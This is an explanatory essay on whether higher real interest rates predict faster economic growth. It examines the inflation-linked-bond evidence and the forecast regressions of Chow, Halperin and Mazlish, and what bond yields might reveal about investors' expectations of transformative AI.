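# Do higher real interest rates signal faster growth? The evidence of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish

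## What did the authors need to show, and why did they use inflation-linked bonds?

A real interest rate is the return on a loan after subtracting inflation. If a lender earns 5% in a year when prices rise by 3%, the nominal rate is 5% and the real rate is about 2%, because the lender can buy about 2% more at the end of the year. Banks and newspapers usually quote the nominal rate. In textbook economics, real rates rise when people expect faster growth, because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now, and borrowers then have to pay more for a loan. Economists still disagree about whether the data support this, and since 2023 the question has also mattered to people trying to work out when investors expect advanced AI.

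Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, then at Stanford, MIT and Oxford, made that connection in *AGI and the EMH*, published in January 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. (AGI is artificial general intelligence. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect public information.) They argued that long-term real rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, within 30 to 50 years, whether they expected it to make everyone rich or kill everyone. Yet the 30-year real rate in the United States ended 2022 at 1.6%. They wrote that either transformative AI is a long way off or markets are badly wrong about it.

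### The Ramsey rule

Suppose everyone in an economy expects to be much richer next year. Few people will want to lend, because an extra dollar means less to them when they are rich, and many will want to borrow against the good times ahead. The interest rate rises until lending and borrowing balance. Economists call the wish behind this behaviour consumption smoothing, and the Ramsey rule puts it in one line:

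r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate over some horizon and g is the yearly growth of consumption over the same horizon. ρ is impatience, including the chance of dying before the loan comes due. θ measures how strongly people want to even out their consumption over time. (The post writes it as σ. The later paper uses σ for its inverse, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution.)

Chow and colleagues give an example with θ = 1 and ρ = 1%, where growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3% and growth of 30% implies 31%. With θ = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If consumption grows by 30% over the year, a dollar next year is worth 1/1.3 of a dollar today. A lender therefore needs about $1.30 back to break even, plus about a cent for impatience, which gives the 31% rate. No real rate in the post's data went above 5%.

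The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the working paper that grew out of the post, gives the usual range for the elasticity as 0.2 to 2, which puts θ between 0.5 and 5. Growth of 30% then implies a real rate of 16% if θ is 0.5 and 151% if θ is 5.

The example also assumes that growth is certain. When growth is uncertain, people save as a precaution, so the paper's version of the rule for that case (with log-normal growth) subtracts ½θ²Var, where Var is the variance of growth. News that raised average growth but made the future much riskier could therefore lower the rate. Faster growth can also fail to raise the rate if people care only about consuming more than their neighbours, or if new goods keep extra spending as valuable as before. The theory strongly suggests that faster growth raises real rates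 but doesn't prove it, so the authors needed data.

They could look for it only on the growth side. Extinction risk also raises r, through ρ, but nobody has a historical series of extinction risk to compare with interest rates. Even on the growth side, a correlation would not prove that consumption smoothing caused it. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin said that firms expecting high returns also push rates up by borrowing more to invest, as AI companies now do to build data centres.

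### Why the horizon has to be long

The testable prediction is that when people expect faster growth over the next ten or twenty years, the real interest rate on a ten- or twenty-year loan is higher today. For horizons of only a year or two, the relationship can reverse.

When a central bank raises its nominal policy rate, the real rate also rises in the short run, because prices and wages adjust slowly. If they all adjusted at once, inflation would rise by the same amount and the real rate would not change. The higher real rate leads households to cut their spending, which lowers growth. In the long run, by contrast, high growth causes high real rates, so a study that mixes the two effects could find no relationship even if both were strong.

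A real interest rate harms the economy when it is above its natural level, the level that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Nobody can observe that level, so we can't cleanly remove the effect of monetary policy from the data. Chow and colleagues therefore look at horizons of ten years or more, by which time prices and wages should have adjusted.

Ten years may not always be long enough for the effects of monetary policy on real rates to fade. Nagel (2024), in *Leaning against inflation experiences*, argues that monetary policy explains a large share of even the decades-long movements in real rates. On this account, people base their long-run inflation expectations on the inflation they have lived through and revise them very gradually, so a central bank facing a public that remembers high inflation has to keep policy tight for years before expectations come down. If that is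 right, some high long-term real rates reflect past inflation and have little to do with future growth. The test still works, but it is noisier than a clean split between the short and long run suggests.

### The inflation that nobody observes

Comparing real interest rates with growth is difficult because most bonds are nominal, meaning they promise a fixed number of dollars or pounds. To get a real rate from a nominal one, a researcher has to subtract the inflation that investors expected at the time, and for most of history there is no market measure of that expectation.

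Economists usually estimate expected inflation with a simple statistical model, the AR(1), which predicts next year's inflation from this year's. Chow and colleagues illustrate the model's weakness with September 2023, when American inflation was falling fast. Prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year, which they take as the model's forecast for the year ahead. Professional forecasters expected 2.7%. On a one-year bond yielding 5%, the real rate would be 1.3% using the model's forecast and 2.3% using the professionals' forecast.

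The example slightly exaggerates the problem, since an AR(1) forecast normally moves part of the way back towards average inflation. But a model that uses only past inflation will still make real rates look too low when inflation is falling and too high when it is rising. Errors of up to a percentage point are large when real rates are mostly between zero and 5%. They can easily hide a true relationship, which is the authors' main explanation for the earlier studies that found no link.

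Another problem with old bonds is that governments sometimes defaulted. Lenders who feared default demanded higher yields, which look like high real rates in the records. The economic historian Paul Schmelzing, who assembled centuries of such records, estimates that real rates rose sharply during the Napoleonic wars, but Chow and colleagues suspect that this rise mostly reflected fear of default. They also suggest that part of the long decline in his series reflects governments becoming safer borrowers. For modern bonds, they subtract an estimate of default risk taken from credit default swaps, which insure lenders against non-payment.

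### Cowen's maxim

Difficulties like these have given the subject a bad reputation. The economist Tyler Cowen's Third Law is that "All propositions about real interest rates are wrong" (Marginal Revolution, *Tyler Cowen's three laws*, 2015). In a 2022 Bloomberg Opinion column, *No One Really Understands Real Interest Rates*, he wrote that American real rates had fallen as deficits grew enormous, although simple theory said deficits should raise them, and that investment does not clearly drop when real rates go up. The only proposition he accepted was that American real rates had largely been falling for a century.

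In 2021, by contrast, John Cochrane said on Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, that a low-growth economy has lower real rates, and he called this "the first principle of macroeconomics". Cowen replied that, if so, it was odd how many smart people got it wrong.

Chow and colleagues admit to "badly violating" the Third Law. They attribute the law mainly to bad measurement and partly to common errors of reasoning. A post at Econlib (2015) describes one such error. People expect a fall in real rates to raise investment, but investment usually falls at the same time, because a weakening economy tends to be what lowered the rates. Chow and colleagues say they avoid the law altogether by measuring real rates with inflation-linked bonds.

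That goes too far. Better data would help with the puzzles that come from guessing at expected inflation, but the puzzle about deficits doesn't depend on measurement errors of a percentage point or so. Cowen also points out in his column that each household buys different things and so faces its own inflation rate. An official price index only averages these rates, and no bond can solve that measurement problem. He returned to it in 2023 in Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?*, where he predicted that AI would make some prices collapse while others hardly moved. Still, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish seem right on the narrower point that, for testing the historical link with growth, it is better to get a real rate directly from a market than to construct one.

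### How an inflation-linked bond pays

Halperin told the Future of Life Institute in *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* that his first job after college was researching and trading inflation-linked bonds at a hedge fund.

The American version is called TIPS, for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities. A ten-year bond might have a principal of $1,000 and a coupon of 2%. If consumer prices rise by 3% in the first year, the Treasury raises the principal to $1,030 and pays 2% of that, or $20.60. If inflation stays at 3% for ten years, the holder receives a final principal of about $1,344, which buys what $1,000 bought at the start. If inflation were 6% instead, the payments would be larger in dollars but would have the same purchasing power.

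A buyer who pays $1,000 for the bond and keeps it until it matures earns 2% a year above inflation, whatever inflation turns out to be. If investors come to want 3% instead, the bond's price falls to about $915, and at that price the same payments yield 3%. The quoted yield is therefore a real rate, set by people with money at stake, and nobody has to estimate expected inflation to find it.

The drawback of inflation-linked bonds is their short history. The yields that Chow and colleagues use start in 1985 for the United Kingdom, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States, where the Treasury issued its first TIPS in 1997. The Canadian and Australian figures cover only the ten-year horizon. That is little data for a claim about decades, and the period includes nothing like an industrial revolution. To widen the sample, the authors also used nominal bonds. In the post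 they compared nominal rates with nominal growth, and in the paper they subtracted professional inflation forecasts, which they had for 89 countries, from nominal rates.

### What else is in the yield

Even an inflation-linked yield is not a pure real rate. It can include a term premium, which compensates investors for uncertainty about future real rates, and a liquidity premium. TIPS are harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasury bonds, so buyers demand a slightly higher yield, which overstates the real rate. Uneasy Money's *Who Sets the Real Rate of Interest?* (2013) warns that this distortion is worst in financial crises.

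TIPS also have a deflation floor, which means the Treasury repays at least the original $1,000 at maturity even if prices have fallen. If prices fell 5%, that sum would buy about 5% more than it did at the start, but the usual yield calculation leaves out this gain. Buyers value the floor, so it tends to pull the quoted yield below the true real rate. British inflation-linked bonds have no such floor.

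Some buyers of linked bonds care little about growth. Staff at NBIM (2012), which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, noted that pension funds and insurers buy these bonds to match what they owe, so real returns may differ from economic growth. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, at which someone who held it to maturity would lose roughly 70% of their purchasing power. It is hard to believe that many buyers accepted that yield because of their view about growth.

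The post uses raw yields regardless. Chow and colleagues write that readers who object can treat the exercise as a test of whether inflation-linked yields predict growth, and leave open whether those yields are true real rates. That is a fair fallback for forecasting growth within the range of past experience, but it is weaker for AI, because extending the result to 30% growth depends on the yield being the r in the Ramsey rule. The paper describes the distortions as "plausibly not too large", probably smaller than the errors that come with nominal bonds, and perhaps stable enough to cancel out over long horizons. It cites earlier research for this but doesn't say how large the distortions are.

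Jens Christensen and Glenn Rudebusch, who co-wrote one of the studies it cites, are more cautious about using raw real yields. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (2026), they call these yields a simple first approximation whose use is "greatly complicated" by term and liquidity premiums that vary over time. They instead use models that split each day's yields into the path of short-term real rates that investors expect and the premiums on top. These estimates are uncertain too, because their four models, all fitted to TIPS data, give answers that differ by about a percentage point.

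Their warning applies only in part to Chow and colleagues. Christensen and Rudebusch have to remove the term premium because they want the natural rate, which they measure as the short-term real rate expected five to ten years ahead. Chow and colleagues can leave it in, because an investor who holds a ten-year linked bond for ten years locks in the whole yield, and that return is the rate in the Ramsey rule at a ten-year horizon. The liquidity premium is a bigger problem. A constant premium would do no harm, since it would shift every observation by the same amount, but the premium jumps in crises, when the outlook for growth is poor. It therefore pushes yields up just when they should fall according to the theory, which would tend to hide the link Chow and colleagues were looking for.

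How much a varying premium matters depends on the size of the change one wants to infer from the yield. A one-point variation is trivial beside the 28-point rise that the Ramsey example predicts for transformative AI, but the historical sample contains no such rise. Growth in these four countries has differed by a few points at most between decades or between countries, and one point is large compared with differences of that size.

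## Did higher real rates precede faster growth?

Chow and colleagues began by plotting the yield on ten-year inflation-linked bonds at the end of each year against average real GDP growth over the following ten years. Each dot stands for one country in one year, so the British dot for 1990 pairs the yield on the last trading day of 1990 with British growth from 1991 to 2000. The plot covers the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. Two more plots make the same comparison at 15 and 20 years, for the United States and the United Kingdom only. Higher yields were generally followed by faster growth. As far as they knew, nobody had published this pattern before.

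A dot lands where the theory predicts only if investors set the yield according to the growth they expected and that growth then arrived. In their 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues test the first condition with surveys of forecasters, so they treat the plots mainly as evidence for the second, that investors' expectations were accurate. An unforeseen recession would weaken the pattern even if investors always followed the Ramsey rule exactly.

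The plots also use GDP, while the Ramsey rule is about consumption. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish chose GDP for simplicity and note that the two grow at similar rates over long periods. A bigger difference is that total GDP also rises with population, whereas the rule concerns growth per person. In the simplest version of the theory, population growth has no effect on real rates, but in models with overlapping generations it raises them. Some of the pattern could therefore come from faster population growth rather than from people expecting to be richer.

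### Eighty dots and ten decades

The plots hold much less information than the number of dots suggests. The November 2023 draft still has the placeholders X, Y and Z for the numbers of data points, but readers can work these out from the start dates. The growth data end in 2022, so the last year-end yield followed by a full decade of growth data is from 2012.

| Country | First year-end yield | Dots at ten years | Complete decades that do not overlap |
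|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1985 | 28 | 3 |
| Canada | 1991 | 22 | 3 |
| Australia | 1995 | 18 | 2 |
| United States | 1999 | 14 | 2 |
| Total | | 82 | 10 |

The American dot for 2000 covers growth from 2001 to 2010, and the dot for 2001 covers growth from 2002 to 2011. The two periods share nine of their ten years. Yields also usually change slowly from year to year, so the second dot mostly repeats the first.

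A strong correlation is more likely to arise by chance when there are fewer independent observations. With 82, a correlation of 0.22 would pass the usual 5% significance test, but with ten it would have to reach 0.63. Even ten is too high a count, because growth in these four countries moves together. The 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic reached all of them at about the same time. At the 20-year horizon there are about 21 dots but only two periods that don't overlap, one British and one American, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

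Chow and colleagues admit most of this. They say they ran no formal statistical tests because they were writing "a blog post not a journal article", and they warn that the data points overlap, that both series are persistent and that growth is correlated across the four countries. They also say that the plots don't identify a cause, since nothing in the data changed growth without changing anything else. In the paper, they repeat these warnings and add no test of the plots, yet they call real rates and later growth "tightly linked", which is too strong a claim to rest on ten decades of data.

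### Two falling series

Real rates fell over most of this period. Obstfeld (2023), in *Natural and Neutral Real Interest Rates*, describes "decades of global decline" before and around the financial crisis. Growth in rich countries slowed too. Two series that both drift downwards will correlate even if they are unrelated, and overlapping ten-year averages make the drift look even smoother.

The two declines could also share a cause. Chow and colleagues mention slower population growth, longer retirements and ageing. Slower growth in the workforce reduces GDP growth, and people who expect a long retirement save more, which lowers interest rates. The dots would then show much the same pattern even if nobody had adjusted their saving because they expected to be richer.

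The fall in rates may also have had nothing to do with growth. Nagel argues that memories of high inflation raise real rates, and finds this relationship in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan. It is about as strong for long-term real rates as for short-term ones. The first British dots are from the mid-1980s, when Britain had just lived through very high inflation. If Nagel is right, British yields would have fallen over the next 25 years as those memories faded, whatever happened to growth.

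Chow and colleagues reply that growth of 30% a year would outweigh all these other influences. As with the liquidity premium, this doesn't resolve the problem in a sample where growth differed by only a few percentage points.

Data in which growth varied more would help most. Chow and colleagues suggest the industrial revolution, China and the fast-growing economies of East Asia, though they had no credible data on real interest rates for those cases. Using changes in rates and expectations instead of their levels also removes much of the problem with trends.

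### Nominal rates and nominal growth

To cover more countries and years, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also plotted data from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. This plot compares ten-year nominal interest rates in 39 countries since 1954 with nominal GDP growth (growth before subtracting inflation) over the following ten years. It slopes upwards too, but they rightly call it "significantly weaker evidence".

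The comparison is hard to interpret because nominal rates and nominal growth both include inflation. Two countries could each have a real interest rate of 2% and real growth of 2%, but inflation of 2% in one and 10% in the other. The first would have a nominal rate and nominal growth of about 4%, and the second about 12% for both. On the plot, these two dots would form an upward-sloping line even though the countries have the same real rate and real growth. Inflation varied enormously between countries and decades after 1954, so it could produce much of the slope by itself.

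The plot shows that lenders had some idea of how much inflation was coming, or at least that high inflation tended to last. This is mild support for treating bond markets as forecasters, but it provides little evidence about growth.

Greece's dot is far below the others. During its debt crisis, investors feared that the government would not repay them and demanded very high interest, while the economy shrank so much that even nominal GDP fell. A growth forecast based on those interest rates would have wrongly predicted a boom. The same error could occur, in a milder form, wherever default is a real possibility.

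### What the fitted line predicts

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pooled the data from inflation-linked bonds across all countries and fitted a straight line, with the real rate as the only predictor of growth. They then used the line to forecast growth from current yields, though they said this meant taking it "far too seriously". The American ten-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, which gave a forecast of 2.6% growth a year until 2032. The British rate was −0.2%, which gave 0.7%.

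The post doesn't print the equation, but two forecasts from the same line are enough to recover it. The rates differ by 1.8 points and the forecasts by 1.9, so each extra point on the real rate adds about 1.06 points of growth. By our calculation, then:

growth ≈ 0.9 + 1.06 × real rate

On the fitted line, growth of 30% a year corresponds to a real rate of about 27%, though because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 31%. At a real rate of 5%, the highest in the data, the line gives growth of only 6.2%.

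So the 27% comes from extending a line more than five times beyond the data it was fitted to. The authors also fitted that line to predict growth from rates, whereas the question for AI is how high rates would go if investors expected 30% growth. When data points scatter around a line, predicting in the other direction requires a different line. If real rates accounted for half of the variation in later growth, for instance, a line fitted the other way round would put the real rate for 30% growth at around 15%. That is still three times the highest rate in the data, so the authors' broad conclusion holds, but the 27% figure deserves little trust.

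The real rate implied by the line also depends on when growth speeds up, because the line links a ten-year yield to average growth over ten years. A rate of 27% corresponds to explosive growth that starts immediately. If the economy instead grows by 2% a year for eight years and then by 30% a year for two, average growth over the decade is about 7%, and the line implies a real rate of only 5.8%, just above the range that investors have already seen.

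The line seems to fit badly even within that range. American real yields peaked in January 2000, when 30-year TIPS yielded 4.39%, according to *US 30-Year Treasury Real Interest Rates* on the unofficial data site Commodities Chart. Ten-year TIPS yielded about the same. At 4.3%, the recovered line gives growth of about 5.5% a year, but the American economy grew by just under 2% a year over the following decade, which included the financial crisis. Bad luck explains some of that difference, but none of the four countries has averaged 5% growth over any full decade since 1985. At the highest yields, the line is well above actual growth, and rounding in the published forecasts is too small to explain the gap.

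The line also gives implausible forecasts when real rates move suddenly. In March 2022 the American ten-year real rate was below −1%, so the line predicted that the economy would shrink slightly for ten years. By December it predicted 2.6% growth. Hardly anyone can have changed their view of the next decade that much in nine months. Chow and colleagues attributed the rise in long-term real rates during 2022 to high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy, and thought it much less plausible that investors had changed their minds about AI.

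### The forecast since 2022

The forecasts run to the end of 2032, so it is too early to judge their accuracy. In 2023 and 2024 the American economy grew by a little under 3% a year, slightly faster than the line predicted, and the British economy grew by less than 1% a year, close to the prediction. A forecaster who expected both countries to keep growing at about the same rate as before would have done about as well.

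American real yields have risen a lot since then. The ten-year real yield averaged 2.18% in June 2026 and 2.78% in October, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, and was 2.95% in early December, according to Lange (2026), *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*. At 2.95%, the line predicts growth of about 4% a year for the next decade, up from 2.6% at the end of 2022. The 30-year real yield also rose, from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.67% on 3 April 2026, according to Commodities Chart.

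Growth of 4% would be fast for the United States but far below 30%. It is also doubtful that investors expect 4%. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% on 16 November. If the line captured investors' expectations, they would have raised their growth forecast for every year of the coming decade by 0.3 points in those ten days.

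The rise in Treasury yields seems to reflect higher real rates and not just higher expected inflation. In *Is It Real?*, Chinn (2026) compared ten-year Treasury yields with TIPS yields from late February to late September and found that most of the increase was real. The economist Tom Lawler concluded from three models of Treasury yields that much of the year's rise came from higher expected short-term interest rates, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). The models gave different estimates of how much the term premium had contributed.

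Investors may expect higher short-term rates because they expect faster growth, or because they expect the central bank to fight inflation for longer. Commentators gave both explanations in 2026. When the 30-year nominal yield reached its highest level since 2004 that September, Phillips (2026), in *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*, linked the sell-off to a strong economic report and renewed fear of inflation. A Reuters columnist pointed to AI investment and a long-run rise in productivity. The fitted line predicts faster growth from higher rates, whichever of these causes raised them.

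### Extinction risk

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish acknowledge another gap in the forecast. The line comes from data on growth, so it applies only to AI that makes people richer. Fear of extinction should also raise real rates, by removing the reason to save, but the authors searched for earlier research comparing such fear with real rates and found "essentially zero".

Chow and colleagues turned instead to studies of individuals. If people save less when they expect to die sooner, at least the first step of the argument holds. In one study from Malawi, a new AIDS treatment reached different areas at different times, and where it raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. In another, also from Malawi, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in crops and livestock. A third study looked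 at people who carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60. Those who learned earlier in life that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

These studies make it believable that people plan less for a future they may not live to see, but they don't show what happens to interest rates. One person who expects to die early can stop saving without affecting the bond market, because everyone else goes on lending. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concede that lower saving by individuals need not raise rates across an economy. Several of the results also concern schooling or farm investment, which respond to a shorter expected life for much the same reason as saving but aren't loans.

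The closest evidence on a shared threat comes from the Cold War, but Chow, Halperin and Mazlish describe it inconsistently. In their post, they write that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less. In the 2023 draft of their paper, they write that surveys linked a higher perceived risk with more saving, then cite a comparison of 19 countries that found the opposite. The draft probably misstates the survey result, since one of the surveys it cites is titled *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. All of this evidence is correlational and comes from small samples, including a survey of 431 Americans.

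Nuclear war also differs from extinction in that people could survive it, which can reverse the effect on real rates. Most people who fear a survivable disaster have a reason to save for it, and economists generally think that such fears lower real rates. If investors came to fear that AI would cause a catastrophe short of extinction, inflation-linked yields might fall.

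## Do real rates rise when forecasters expect more growth?

The Ramsey rule is about the growth people expect, which may not happen, so plots of realised growth test it only indirectly. Chow and colleagues tested it more directly by comparing real rates with economists' growth forecasts from the time. This comparison was the main new evidence they added when they turned their post into a working paper.

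The forecasts come from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys forecasters at banks and consultancies about 89 countries. Its longest series start in 1989. It ran the survey twice a year until 2014 and has run it every quarter since. In an April 2025 survey, for example, forecasters would predict growth for each year from 2025 to 2030 and average growth for 2031 to 2035 (Halperin and Mazlish 2025, *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*). Together these forecasts cover about ten years, so researchers can compare them with a ten-year interest rate.

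The latest version of the working paper by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish dates from June 2026, but the coefficients below come from the November 2023 draft, which they marked as preliminary. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), who study bond yields around AI releases in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (revised July 2026), describe the working paper's result as a positive correlation between real rates and both expected and realised growth.

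### Two real rates and a deduction for default

Chow and colleagues measured the real rate in two ways. For 14 countries, they used the yields on inflation-linked bonds. Their plots show four of these countries, and the other ten include France, Israel, Chile and Japan. For a much larger group of countries, they subtracted forecasters' expected inflation from the yield on a ten-year nominal bond.

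To allow for default, the authors turned the yearly premium on credit default swaps, the insurance against non-payment, into a probability of default. They assumed that lenders recover 60% of their money after a default and used the formula

P = 1 − exp(−S × T / (1 − R))

where P is the probability of default, S the yearly premium, T the number of years and R the share that lenders recover. A premium of 1% on a ten-year bond implies a 22% chance of default over the decade, or about 2.5% a year. Chow and colleagues then subtracted the yearly probability from the bond's yield.

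This deduction, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish describe it, is too large. They would subtract 2.5 percentage points for a lender with a 2.5% chance each year of losing 40% of the money, but that lender needs about one extra point of interest to break even, since 2.5% of 40% is 1%.

The excess could create a false link between real rates and expected growth. If a debt scare adds one point to both a country's swap premium and its bond yield, the measured risk-free rate falls by 1.5 points even though the true rate hasn't moved. Forecasters tend to cut their growth forecasts in a debt scare, so the data would show real rates and expected growth falling together.

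Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also tried subtracting the swap premium itself, which is roughly the right amount, and report that the results stayed significant and kept their direction. They don't give the coefficients. They acknowledge that the swaps pay out in dollars while most of the bonds are in local currency, which a government can print to avoid default. They had swap prices for only 62 countries, so the regressions may cover fewer than 89.

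Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also removed outliers, dropping cases where the ten-year growth forecast changed by more than half a percentage point between two surveys or the real rate by more than three. They did this because the dates of surveys and interest rates don't always match, which matters most in volatile periods. But the rule also discards the largest changes in expected growth. They report that with the outliers included, every coefficient keeps its sign and most remain statistically significant.

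### What the coefficients mean

Chow and colleagues fitted straight lines that predict the real rate from expected growth, which is the direction that matters for the AI question. The line in their post instead predicted growth from the rate. They first used levels to test whether real rates are higher where and when forecasters expect more growth. They then used changes to test whether real rates rise when forecasters raise their growth forecasts. The table gives the slope of each line.

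| Comparison | Linked yields, GDP | Linked yields, consumption | Nominal minus forecast inflation, GDP | Nominal minus forecast inflation, consumption | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 to 0.27 (linked); 0.01 (nominal) |
| Change since the last survey | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Change over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
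| Change over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

All the coefficients are positive. The twelve for changes average 0.53, and eleven are significant at the 5% level. On average, then, the real rate rises by 0.53 percentage points when forecasters raise expected annual growth by one point. If nothing else moves both expected growth and the real rate, the coefficient estimates θ in the Ramsey rule. An estimate of 0.53 is near the bottom of the usual range for θ, 0.5 to 5, so real rates seem to respond to growth less than many economists assume.

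Suppose investors came to expect growth of 30% a year instead of 2%, a rise of 28 percentage points. At the average coefficient, the real rate would rise by 14.8 points. It would rise by 5.6 points at a coefficient of 0.2, about the lowest in the table, and by 28 points at a coefficient of 1, about the highest. Even the smallest of these increases would take the American ten-year real rate from about 3% to about 8.6%.

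The calculation assumes that the line stays straight far outside the data. The biggest revision between surveys that the outlier rule kept was half a point, and 28 points is 56 times that. Halperin puts little weight on such numbers. He told Benzell and Fradkin in *Basil Halperin*, an episode of their podcast Justified Posteriors, that macroeconomics does not have "an amazing track record" of precise predictions, and that his argument relies on the direction of the effect.

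Chow, Halperin and Mazlish trust the coefficients for changes more than those for levels. If they overestimate a country's default risk by the same amount in every survey, the error drops out when they subtract one survey from the next. The estimated levels do look wrong. At expected GDP growth of 2%, the line for inflation-linked bonds gives a real rate of about −0.9%, but under the simple Ramsey rule the rate is positive whenever people are impatient and expect growth. Precautionary saving could lower the rate, or the researchers could have subtracted too much from bond yields for default risk.

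The levels coefficient is also only a third as large in the bigger sample as in the sample of linked bonds. Chow and colleagues attribute this to noisy inflation forecasts and noisy measures of default risk, which matter more in emerging markets. But random noise in the real rate would only scatter the dots around the line. The errors would have to be related to growth to flatten it. The default deduction could again be the cause, because emerging economies often have both faster expected growth and higher swap premiums. Subtracting too much would then make real rates look lowest in some of the countries where forecasters expect the fastest growth.

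### Shared trends and shared shocks

The levels regressions have a more basic weakness. They have no separate terms for countries or years, so they mix comparisons between countries with comparisons between periods. The comparisons between periods have the same problem as the plots of realised growth, because both series were falling. Countries also differ in many ways that affect interest rates, such as how much people trust the central bank.

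Regressions in changes remove fixed differences between countries, and the constant absorbs a steady downward drift. But they don't remove shocks that hit all countries at once. In late 2008, forecasters in many countries became gloomier while bond markets everywhere were in turmoil, and the regression treats each country's changes as independent of the others.

Adding a term for each survey date would let the regression compare countries within the same survey. If real rates rose more in Chile than in Sweden when forecasters became more optimistic about Chile than about Sweden between April and October, a global trend would be a much harder explanation to defend. Halperin and Mazlish included such terms in some of their 2025 regressions, along with standard errors that allow for correlation across countries, so the data can support this test. The standard errors in the 2023 draft correct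 only for persistence over time, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

The R² is highest for five-year changes, which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish find encouraging because short-term noise should matter least over that horizon. But the five-year periods overlap heavily, like the decades in the plots, so the 183 observations for inflation-linked bonds amount to far fewer independent ones.

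R² is the share of the variation in real rates that the regression line accounts for. In the regressions that use changes, it never exceeds 10% and is often 1% or 2%. Other forces therefore cause nearly all the ordinary movement in real rates, as Chow and colleagues accept. At a coefficient of 0.53, even the largest forecast revision they kept would move the real rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The American ten-year real yield rose by more than that, 0.29 points, between 6 and 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes.

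The coefficient can be correct even if the R² is low. A low R² matters little for a rise of 15 points, but it makes a modest change in yields an unreliable signal about growth.

### The missing patent test

Even a well-designed regression in changes can't establish that growth expectations move real rates. Forecasters watch the bond market and may raise their growth forecasts because yields have gone up. A large government spending plan might raise both yields and growth forecasts. The regression could also understate the link if a central bank raises rates and forecasters expect a long slump as a result, because real rates would then rise while growth forecasts fell.

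Chow and colleagues planned to solve this with a measure from a 2017 study by Leonid Kogan and co-authors, which infers the value of new patents from the share prices of the companies that own them. An unexpectedly valuable batch of patents should raise growth forecasts for reasons unrelated to monetary policy or government borrowing. If real rates then rose, growth expectations would be the likely cause. But growth expectations might raise rates partly by leading companies to borrow and invest more, so the test would not isolate consumption smoothing.

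In the November 2023 draft, the section on this test consists of one sentence, which states that new patents raise both future growth and real interest rates, followed by the words "In progress". It contains no data or estimates. The abstract nevertheless claims that higher growth expectations "cause" higher long-term real rates.

Halperin repeated that claim in his MIT thesis of May 2024, *Essays in Monetary Policy and Growth*, in the summary of the chapter based on the paper. By December 2024 the paper had a new title, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, and its abstract stated that growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher rates. Neither the summary nor the abstract mentions patents. Andrews and Farboodi write only of a correlation when they describe the June 2026 version. The word "cause" does not show that the authors completed the test, since they were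 already using it when the section was empty. The regressions above support a correlation, but the causal part of the claim still depends on theory.

### Forecasters who overreact

Survey forecasts are useful here only if they resemble what investors expect. Halperin and Mazlish have since used the same surveys to test whether forecasters' mistakes are predictable, and found a systematic flaw in long-term forecasts. They compared each forecast error with the forecasters' latest revision and with their previous forecast, pooling data on GDP, inflation, consumption and investment. They measured everything relative to what is normal for each country and horizon, so that Venezuela's extreme inflation wouldn't outweigh Switzerland's.

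In forecasts six to ten years ahead, both the revision and the earlier forecast predict the error, which neither would do if forecasters used their information well. The outcome fell short by an extra 0.21 standard deviations on average after forecasters raised a forecast by one standard deviation, and by 0.44 when the earlier forecast had been one standard deviation above normal. Both figures are more than double those for five-year forecasts. For the current year, by contrast, forecasters revised too little.

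Halperin and Mazlish then corrected the forecasts for these habits, using only data available at the time. The corrections reduced squared errors in the six- to ten-year forecasts by about 22%, so the pattern is stable enough to be useful. It also holds when they leave out every forecast whose horizon includes the 2008 crisis.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in their 2023 draft, from plots of realised growth, that growth expectations were "indeed rational". The 2025 results contradict that for long-term surveys. The regressions on expected growth can still be valid if expectations are not rational, because under the Ramsey rule real rates depend on the growth people expect, even when they are wrong. The regressions do assume that investors share the forecasters' beliefs.

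If investors revise their growth expectations less than forecasters do, the coefficients are too small. Suppose θ is 1 and good news leads forecasters to add 0.4 points to expected growth, while investors add only 0.2. The real rate rises by 0.2 points, and the regression gives a coefficient of 0.5. This could be one reason the average estimate is so low. If investors overreact as much as forecasters do, the coefficient is about right, but yields are a worse guide to the growth that follows.

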